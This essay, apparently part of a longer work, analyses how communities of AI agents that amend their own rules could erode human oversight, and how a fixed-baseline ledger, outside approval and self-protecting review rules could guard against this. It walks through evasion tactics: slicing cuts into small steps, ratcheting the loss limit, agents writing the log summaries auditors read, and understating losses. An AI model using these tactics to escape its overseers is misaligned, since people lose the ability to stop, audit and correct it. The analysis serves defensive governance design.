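Suppose a community of agents does the purchasing for a company, and each agent can make one payment a minute. Over several months, its members propose six amendments:

1. Keep summaries of the agents' logs instead of the whole logs, to save storage.
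2. Raise the largest payment an agent may make without approval from $500 to $700.
3. Audit 7% of actions each month instead of 10%.
4. Require two people to stop an agent instead of one, after a supervisor stopped the wrong agent.
5. Cut the notice before a vote on new rules from seven days to two.
6. Appoint a new independent auditor.

The audit figures in the ledger show the chance of catching an agent that makes 30 fraudulent payments in a month. At first, each payment has a 10% chance of being audited, and an auditor reading whole logs recognises 90% of the fraudulent payments she sees. The agent escapes only if all 30 go undetected, so the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.91^30, or 94.1%. If she reads summaries instead, she recognises only 80%.

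The ledger below shows the totals if every amendment takes effect. The amendments do not change the sixth oversight function, reversing actions, so the ledger replaces it with a combined measure, the most a rogue agent could spend without approval before people stop it.

| After amendment | Harmful actions found in logs | Spending approved first | Longest time to stop an agent | Rogue spending before a stop | Chance that the audit catches the fraud | Notice |
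|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 90% | 80% | 4 min | $2,000 | 94.1% | 7 days |
| 1. Log summaries | 80% | 80% | 4 min | $2,000 | 91.8% | 7 days |
| 2. Higher spending limit | 80% | 74% | 4 min | $2,800 | 91.8% | 7 days |
| 3. Fewer audits | 80% | 74% | 4 min | $2,800 | 82.3% | 7 days |
| 4. Two people to stop | 80% | 74% | 6 min | $4,200 | 82.3% | 7 days |
| 5. Shorter notice | 80% | 74% | 6 min | $4,200 | 82.3% | 2 days |
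| 6. New auditor | 80% | 74% | 6 min | $4,200 | 95.2% | 2 days |
| *Largest loss allowed from the baseline* | *15 points* | *10 points* | *3 min* | *$1,500* | *10 points* | *2 days* |

The limits in the last row apply under either baseline, but the decisions differ.

| Amendment | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log summaries | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Higher spending limit | Passes | Passes |
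| 3. Fewer audits | Passes, with a loss of 9.5 points | Needs an offset or outside approval, with a total loss of 11.8 points |
| 4. Two people to stop | Passes, adding $1,400 | Needs an offset or outside approval, with a total increase of $2,200 |
| 5. Shorter notice | Fails as one cut, but passes as three | Needs outside approval, though a cut to five days would pass |
| 6. New auditor | Passes | Passes |

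The audit cut would have passed under the fixed baseline if the logs had stayed complete, because the chance of catching the fraud would have fallen only to 85.8%. The two-person rule would also have passed on its own, because it adds two minutes to the stopping time and the limit is an increase of three. But agents can now spend $700 in each of those minutes.

The moving baseline catches the large cut in notice, but the agents can get around it by cutting notice from seven days to five, then three, then two. Two days might not be long enough to organise a drill, so the shorter notice could also make later reviews worse.

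### Does the review block useful reform?

An agent could fairly object that a fixed baseline delays half of the community's amendments, even though each one solves a real problem. But the agents could solve most of those problems in other ways. The two-person rule, for example, is meant to prevent mistaken shutdowns. The agents could instead let one person pause an agent immediately and require a second person to agree before anyone cancels its work, which would keep the stopping time at four minutes. To shorten the notice period, they could ask for a two-day period limited to amendments that affect no oversight function.

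A harder case is a control that has stopped being useful. ISACA's *Intent Drift in the Age of Agentic AI* describes security controls that organisations keep after the threat has changed, such as login requests that users approve on their phones, and warns that AI agents will copy such controls across thousands of systems. A review that protected the original wording would preserve them for ever, but one that measures functions would let them go, because removing a control that no longer stops anything won't worsen the test results. This works only if the tests include whatever the control was meant to stop, since a safeguard against a rare kind of fraud will look useless if nobody plants that fraud.

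Agents may also become more trustworthy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in long chains of work, and says developers can relax approval requirements when agents have demonstrated their reliability. The ledger would still correctly record this as a loss of oversight, because people would control less than before, but the outside approver can decide that the agents' reliability justifies the loss.

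A record of repeated approvals doesn't show that a supervisor read the requests, because a tired supervisor who approves everything unread produces the same record. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) suggests that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, the system might safely automate those decisions. Whoever approves such a rule change should first ask how many bad requests, planted as a test, the supervisor rejected.

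Proposals to tighten control should usually move faster than proposals to loosen it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) requires two signatures before a permissive change, but lets one authorised person make a restrictive change immediately and notify others afterwards. Its reason is that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. This reasoning seems slightly too simple, because a stricter approval rule can overload the people who have to apply it. Restrictive amendments could take effect at once and still go into the ledger for testing.

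### How precise are the scores?

The figures in the audit column come from a formula, and no real review could measure them to a tenth of a percentage point. The audit cut fails because 82.3% is below the minimum of 84.1%. If reviewers planted 100 frauds and caught 82, the margin of error would be about 7.5 points either way, so they could not tell whether the true detection rate was above or below the minimum. They would need about 1,700 planted frauds, each with 30 payments, to narrow the margin to 1.8 points, the gap between the two percentages.

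Lonkar proposes a third possible result, "inconclusive", which leaves the current version in place. An amendment passes only if the evidence shows that the loss is within the limit after allowing for sampling error and evaluator bias. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the amendment, but it requires a lot of testing. Suppose a community tests six measures, accepts a 5% overall chance of a wrong pass, and wants to recognise a proposal that clears the limit by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the margin split evenly between the two sources of error, Lonkar's planning formula gives about 19,000 test cases and 77,000 calibration cases per measure for the first proposal alone. The formula is deliberately conservative, and later proposals need more cases.

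Software can replay 19,000 payment requests, but people cannot hold that many drills for stopping an agent, so there the community will have to rely on perhaps a dozen drills and some judgement. The ledger should make this clear with an entry such as "between five and eight minutes in 12 drills" instead of a single average.

Accurate scores can also mislead. Tallam argues that if overseers watch some parts of an agent more closely than others, the pressure to perform pushes changes into the parts they watch less, even if the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. Amendments could likewise drift toward whatever the ledger leaves out. A reviewer should therefore be able to send an amendment to the outside approver over a specific worry that no score reflects. False precision is a good reason not to let scores approve amendments by themselves, but a much weaker reason not to measure, because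 voters would then have only the proposer's description and the current rules.

### Should the new auditor offset the other five?

The new auditor should offset the audit cut but none of the other losses. In the example, she examines an extra 5% of actions, which raises the share audited to 12% and the chance of catching the fraud to 95.2%, slightly above the original level. The agents could therefore resubmit the audit cut together with her appointment, and the combined proposal would pass once she had started work.

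She doesn't improve the community's ability to stop an agent. A rogue agent could still spend $4,200 in six minutes, and she might not discover it until three weeks later. She also doesn't give anyone more time to read an amendment before the vote. If the community averaged all its scores, her work could seem to make up for these losses.

Even the audit offset depends on details missing from the amendment's title. The auditor will read summaries of the logs, and if the agents write those summaries, they can leave out the payments she most needs to see. A better offset would keep whole logs for 90 days and let her choose which to read. She also needs to be independent in practice, so the agents should have no say in her pay or dismissal. If she is an AI system, the model she runs on matters too. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for agent economies whose claims remain untested, acknowledges that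 when several checkers share one language model, their errors become almost perfectly correlated.

The ledger should link the two amendments, so that audits return to 10% if the auditor leaves and isn't replaced. Because it records totals, the agents cannot use her to offset both the audit cut and a later amendment. They could still use up the small surplus she creates. *SAHOO* (2026), which describes safeguards for self-improving AI systems, avoids this by measuring any decline from the best quality reached so far. That would be reasonable for auditors, though, as mentioned earlier, it discourages temporary improvements.

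### After an amendment takes effect

Forecasts can be wrong because agents change their behaviour when the rules change. The community expected people to approve 74% of spending under the $700 limit. If agents start to prefer suppliers who charge $690, the true share might fall to 66% within six weeks. The total loss would then be 14 points, which exceeds the ten-point limit. Each ledger entry therefore needs a date on which somebody compares the forecast with what happened.

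A limited trial would reveal some of these effects sooner. Lonkar recommends restricting the share of requests, the tools or the amount of money involved, and deciding beforehand what will end the trial and who may end it. The agent is not allowed to change itself during the trial, because people would then be monitoring something they had not tested.

A weak trial may approve every proposed change. In the four command-line runs where Tayebati and colleagues had to rely on later sessions instead of replay, their system rejected none of the agents' proposed rules. Some of those rules may have been good, but others may have had unnoticed side effects. A trial of an oversight amendment should include planted harmful actions and run long enough to encounter some of them.

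If a measure crosses its limit, the earlier rule should return without another vote. Several amendments may have contributed to the breach, so the community should decide in advance which to undo first. In the example, undoing either the spending increase or the two-person rule would bring rogue spending back below $3,500. Undoing the most recent amendment first is simple and avoids arguments in an emergency.

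Under *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, administrators reverse a faulty policy by republishing the old one as a new version and cancelling every permission issued under the faulty one. Otherwise an agent might keep a $700 payment authorisation after the limit had returned to $500. Lonkar adds that people should rehearse the recovery, which may involve restoring a saved copy of an agent's memory or carrying out new transactions to counteract the ones it made.

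Some losses are permanent. If the community repeals the first amendment after a year, it will keep whole logs from then on, but it cannot recover the ones it discarded. Tallam also treats delay as a risk in itself, because the longer a change lasts, the more of an agent's memory and behaviour reflects it. The outside approver should have to agree in advance to any amendment that destroys records, even if the measured loss is within the limit.

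### Who evaluates the amendments?

Agents could test an amendment in minutes, but they have a stake in the result. An agent that waits an hour for each approval benefits if the evaluator underestimates the value of that approval. People have the authority to protect those outside the community, but they have little time and may need help understanding a technical amendment.

A sensible division of work would have AI evaluators run the tests and people control what counts as a test. The evaluators should run on different models from the voting agents, have no vote, and gain nothing when an amendment passes. People would choose which harmful actions to plant, keep them secret, and decide every case that exceeds a limit.

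AI evaluators can make systematic mistakes even when they have no stake in the outcome. During development, Tayebati and colleagues found that their AI judges penalised agents for using harmless read-only tools. The judges blamed those tools in 14% of the explanations the researchers sampled, and wrongly gave 31 scores of zero. After the researchers added guidance, the share fell to 0.17%, with one wrong zero. The error might have gone unnoticed if the judges had produced only scores.

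People should repeat some of the evaluator's work, choosing the cases at random after it has submitted its results. Suppose the evaluator reviews 20 amendments a week and misjudges two of them, and people recheck two of the 20. They have about a 19% chance of finding an error in any one week, but nearly 90% over ten weeks. Rechecking can therefore expose an unreliable evaluator, but it will usually miss a single bad decision.

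The agents also need a way to appeal. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* points out that any automatic verifier can make mistakes, so designers have to decide who audits it, how it reports its margin of error, and what happens when it wrongly blocks something. An agent that thinks a test was faulty should be able to ask for a human to repeat it.

Human evaluators may deteriorate too. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes that a person authorise each increase in an agent's autonomy after reading a clear account of what would change, while reductions need no approval. It calls this move from catching errors to authorising changes a bet, which people can lose if they grow complacent. To check for complacency, the outside approver should occasionally receive a planted amendment that she ought to reject.

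A public regulator could be the outside approver, but probably not soon. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise that overseeing agents requires, and that occasional monitoring does not give EU regulators adequate tools to intervene. For now the approver would more likely be a separate team at the company or a hired auditor, and either may feel pressure to keep the agents productive.

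### Twenty amendments a week

The human workload depends mostly on how many amendments affect something people do. Suppose a community proposes 20 amendments a week, and software finds that 12 cause no measurable loss, five need to be tested with a drill or planted requests, and three exceed a limit.

| Human task | Cases per week | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the summary of an amendment with no measurable loss | 12 | 10 minutes | 2 hours |
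| Run a drill or plant requests | 5 | 3 hours | 15 hours |
| Decide on an amendment that exceeds a limit | 3 | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| Repeat the evaluator's work on a random sample | 2 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Compare earlier forecasts with results | 10 | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| All tasks | | | 42 hours |

This is slightly more than one full-time job, which a company could afford if the agents do valuable work. But agents can write amendments much faster than that. The trading agent described earlier made 56 revisions in five weeks, or about 11 a week. If a hundred agents each proposed amendments at that rate, they would produce about 1,100 a week, and reviewing them would take nearly 60 people by the same estimates. Most of the trading agent's revisions concerned trading strategies, though, so amendments to oversight rules might be much rarer.

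If people tested all 20 amendments as one package, a single set of drills might take six hours instead of 15, and it would also measure how the amendments interact. When a package fails, reviewers can split it in half and test each half. Both halves may pass separately, which would mean that only the combination is harmful. The agents would then have to choose which half they want.

A community could also start from the hours available and work out how many amendments it can review. With 20 human hours a week, that would be about nine, and the current rules would stay in force while the rest waited. The agents would have to decide which amendments they most wanted, and they would have a reason not to submit trivial ones, since each would take a place in the queue.

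## Who may reset the baseline or change the review itself?

Agents should not be able to reset the baseline or change the review by their own vote. A fixed baseline goes out of date, so someone must be able to replace it, but replacing it also cancels every loss recorded since the old one was set. Amending the review can have the same effect more directly, by raising the loss limit or abolishing the review. If an ordinary majority can do these things, the loss limit restrains the agents only as long as they want it to.

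### Reasons to replace a baseline

The founders may have recorded the baseline incorrectly. Suppose they recorded that a supervisor could stop an agent in two minutes, but she had known when the drill would start and would otherwise have needed five. Every unannounced drill since then would show a three-minute loss that no amendment caused.

New technology can also change what a rule does. In the purchasing example, a rogue agent could spend $2,000 in the four minutes that people needed to stop it. If new agents make payments ten times as fast, a rogue one could spend $20,000 in the same four minutes. The baseline would have to drop to 24 seconds to keep the possible loss at $2,000.

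When reviewers correct a wrong measurement or convert an old figure to suit faster agents, they can still carry all the recorded losses over to the new baseline.

Resetting the baseline is different when the first rules were too strict or the agents have earned more freedom. Suppose that after a year of good results, the outside approver lets agents spend more without approval, and this uses nine of the ten points the loss limit allows. Only one point is left, so almost any further cut in oversight will need her approval, although she has already accepted most of the loss. A reset would give the agents the full ten points again.

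Resetting the baseline regularly would let losses of oversight accumulate. With a loss limit of 10% and a reset every year, agents that always use their full allowance would leave 90% of the original oversight after one year, 59% after five and 35% after ten. The baseline would still move, but in larger and less frequent steps. Agents will probably press hardest for a reset when the limit has just started to block amendments, which is when the limit is most useful.

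### Resets by date, by approval and with two baselines

A community could reset the baseline at fixed dates, such as every third January. Nobody could choose a convenient moment for a reset, and the agents would not need to argue for one. But they could cut oversight by 10% in December and by another 10% in January, leaving 81% of the original level after a few weeks. The community could prevent this by also counting losses from the last six months of each period against the new allowance. Resets would also happen regardless of how well oversight was working, so dangerous losses would become part of the new baseline along with justified ones.

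An outside body can ask why the agents want a reset and grant it for one oversight function but not the others. But the agents can keep asking, and a single approval stops the review from counting earlier losses. If the body has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each request, and the agents apply every month, the chance of at least one wrong approval in a year is about 72%. Limiting the agents to one request a year would reduce this to 10%.

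The community could also keep the original baseline on record beside the new one. Each ballot would then show how much oversight has been lost since the last reset and since the beginning. The second total is easy to ignore, so it should have its own limit. Suppose the agents may cut oversight by up to 10% from the current baseline and 30% from the original. If they cut the full 10% in each of three periods, resetting the baseline each time, 73% of the original oversight remains. In the fourth period, they can cut only about 4% of what is left before they reach the 30% limit.

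It is probably safest to have an outside body decide on resets while the original baseline stays in force with a wider limit. That limit may eventually become outdated too. People would then have to decide whether to accept a loss of more than 30%, which is a much clearer question than whether to accept another 10%.

### The US rule on cumulative impacts, 1978 to 2026

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major actions, but it does not use the term "cumulative effects". The duty to assess cumulative effects came from regulations that President Carter ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to write in 1977. He told other agencies to follow them, and in 1978 the Council issued the definition of cumulative impact described earlier.

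People knew by 1989 that this was a weak foundation. That year, the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, Alan Hill, asked for statutory authority at a Senate hearing, according to a footnote in the Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). He said the regulations rested solely on an executive order, and that such orders "are always subject to challenge". Congress never gave the Council that authority.

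The definition remained in force until July 2020, when the Council, under President Trump, narrowed the effects that agencies had to consider and dropped cumulative impacts. The Council restored them in April 2022, under President Biden, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

On 20 January 2025, Trump returned to office, revoked Carter's order and gave the Council 30 days to propose rescinding its regulations. In February the Council removed all of them through an interim final rule, which an agency issues before answering public comments. The Council received about 108,000 submissions, of which some 90,000 were form letters and 457 were unique. On 8 January 2026 it finalized the removal without changes.

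In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial" deference on what an environmental statement should cover. It also held that the Act does not require an agency to consider the effects of upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or place. An agency that approves an oil railway, for example, would not have to assess new wells at one end or refineries at the other. Agencies may still consider other projects, but opponents will find it harder to win a lawsuit against an agency that doesn't.

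Individual departments then rewrote their own procedures. In February 2026 the Interior Department issued a final rule rescinding more than 80% of its regulations under the Act, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* notes that the department now publishes its policies in an online handbook instead of issuing them as regulations.

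The Council's main argument for removing its regulations was that, without Carter's order, the Act let it advise other agencies but not bind them, so it had no choice. In November 2024 an appeals court panel had concluded that the Council lacked authority to bind other agencies, although a majority of the court's active judges later said the panel had not needed to decide the point. Supporters of the removal also argued that opponents of development had used the Act to stifle infrastructure, and that each agency could design better procedures for its own work.

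Critics replied that Congress had accepted the regulations by referring to them in many later statutes, and that in 2004 the Supreme Court had described the Council on Environmental Quality as having authority to issue them. They expected more confusion, more lawsuits and weaker reviews once every agency followed its own procedures. The Council called these harms speculative.

Some critics also said the Council should have assessed the environmental effects of the removal itself. The Council replied that the Act exempts decisions over which an agency has no discretion. It added that the removal, "standing on its own", would not significantly affect the environment because it approved no project, so any harm would come from later decisions by other agencies.

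The old regulations had not required agencies to assess changes to their own procedures, so this may well be legally sound. But the second argument would exempt almost any change to a review, because such changes cause harm through later decisions. The Council had prepared environmental assessments when it issued the regulations in 1978 and amended them in 1986, 2022 and 2024.

The Act still requires agencies to prepare a detailed statement on major actions that significantly affect the environment, study alternatives, use reliable data and consult the Council about their procedures. Agencies may still consider cumulative effects, but the Council's regulations no longer require it. In its September 2025 guidance, the Council also says that agencies need not consider effects they cannot prevent because a third party would cause them.

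The government removed the regulations openly, not gradually, and voters can hold it to account. The view of what agencies should count has also changed after each change of president since 2017. A loss limit would not have helped, because the same officials could have removed it too. If agents' review depended on an ordinary rule, it could be removed in the same way.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

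Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has also rewritten rules meant to restrain it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) promised to pause development or delay new models whenever safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. The last version before the rewrite (Anthropic, 2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general pledge.

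| Situation | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause development or delay release | Do not train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every rival with a similar model has strong safeguards and Anthropic doesn't |
| Rivals are less careful | No excuse for weaker safeguards, except in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones | Many stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
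| More capable models are coming | Define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below | Describe the safeguards for a threshold before training or deploying a model that reaches it | No list of controls for future levels; developers should make a strong argument that risk is contained |

In 2023, Anthropic's exception for careless rivals covered only an emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the second version widened it to any developer that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They describe version 3.0 as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

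Version 3.0 weakened other commitments. Protection against theft of a model by a hostile state became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic dropped its promise to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks from any model able to do an entry-level researcher's job. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks.

The amendment did not lower existing safeguards, and it added several commitments. Anthropic must now publish a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must approve the report. Outside experts must review any report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information. Anthropic also promised a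 significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, and added a category for sabotage by AI systems. It now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Williams and Freund think the extra transparency helps make up for the lost pledge. Under the separate limits described earlier for each oversight function, it could not, because risk reports help people see a danger, while the pledge was about stopping. A company can publish an excellent report on a model and still release it.

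Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version: tests had not shown clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

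Williams and Freund mention another reason. If passing a threshold triggers a very costly response, the company has an incentive not to admit that it has passed it. Agents that face a strict loss limit will likewise have a reason to underestimate losses.

Some of the earlier changes look like sensible corrections. The first version required tests every three months, and in 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months because teams were rushing the tests. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) also admits that its latest tests at the time had finished three days late, so a critic could see the same change as a company relaxing a deadline it had just missed. In May 2025, the month it first put a particular security standard into effect, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that such theft hardly affected the risks in question.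 Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that requirements changed somewhat when they became inconvenient. An outside approver would have had to decide which explanation was right.

The pledge may never have been as firm as it seemed, because Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and nobody outside the company has a veto. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", or making a commitment it could not undo, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Someone replied that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the company was binding itself in this way.

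Every version of the policy since 2023 was still on Anthropic's website in mid-2026, so outsiders could make the comparison in the table. But the policy only requires the company to log differences from the previous draft, so the baseline moves with each revision. The May 2026 page has marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but none for the complete rewrite. The policy also changes often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, four revisions and less than five months after version 3.0. Some revisions strengthen it, such as one in April that let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. A ledger with a fixed baseline would list each promise from 2023 and record what happened to it.

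### Protecting the review from the agents it restrains

The review must cover the rule that creates it, or agents can remove that rule first and then weaken everything else. Ordinary measurements will not detect such a change. If the agents vote to raise the loss limit from 10% to 60%, then on the day the amendment passes, supervisors can stop an agent as quickly as before and auditors find as many frauds. The ledger would show no loss, for the same reason that the Council found no environmental effect in removing its regulations.

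Reviewers could instead judge such an amendment by the largest loss it would allow. Raising the limit from 10% to 60% would then count as a loss of 50 points, and the agents could not pass it alone. But they could first raise the limit to 20%, which counts as 10 points and just meets the old limit of 10%. They could then raise it to 30%, bringing the total to 20 points, which just meets the new limit of 20%. By repeating this, they could raise the limit as far as they liked without ever breaking it.

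The outside approver should therefore decide on every amendment that loosens the review, however small. That includes changes to the loss limit, the baseline, the list of oversight functions, the test cases and the definition of an amendment. It also includes changes to who appoints the evaluators and the approver, and to their budgets. Cutting the approver's hours by half may weaken the review more than doubling the loss limit would.

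The agents might still amend the rule that requires outside approval. The founders can guard against this by making the rule cover itself, as in "nobody may change the review, or this sentence, without outside approval". If they used a second rule to protect the first, they would need a third to protect the second, and so on.

However, if the agents control the software that counts votes and publishes the rules, they can ignore a written limit. The limits therefore have to be out of their reach, like the overseer's code in *Internal vs. External*. They must be kept on servers and behind passwords that only people control.

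This moves the problem to the people who hold the passwords. The company that runs the agents could abolish the review to save money, just as Anthropic's board could drop the pledge to pause. A law could stop the company, but a legislature could repeal it. No arrangement can prevent everyone from changing the review, and trying to create one would be unwise because nobody could then fix a badly designed review.

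The founders can choose who has the final say, preferably someone who answers to the people at risk. They should also decide who takes over if the approver resigns or her organisation closes. Until a replacement starts work, amendments that reduce oversight should wait, because otherwise the agents or the company would benefit from leaving the post empty.

Any change to the review should also take effect only after a delay, perhaps six months, during which the old review still applies to every amendment. Nobody could then abolish the review and immediately make amendments it would have blocked. The delay would give customers, employees and regulators time to object, though it would not stop a determined company.
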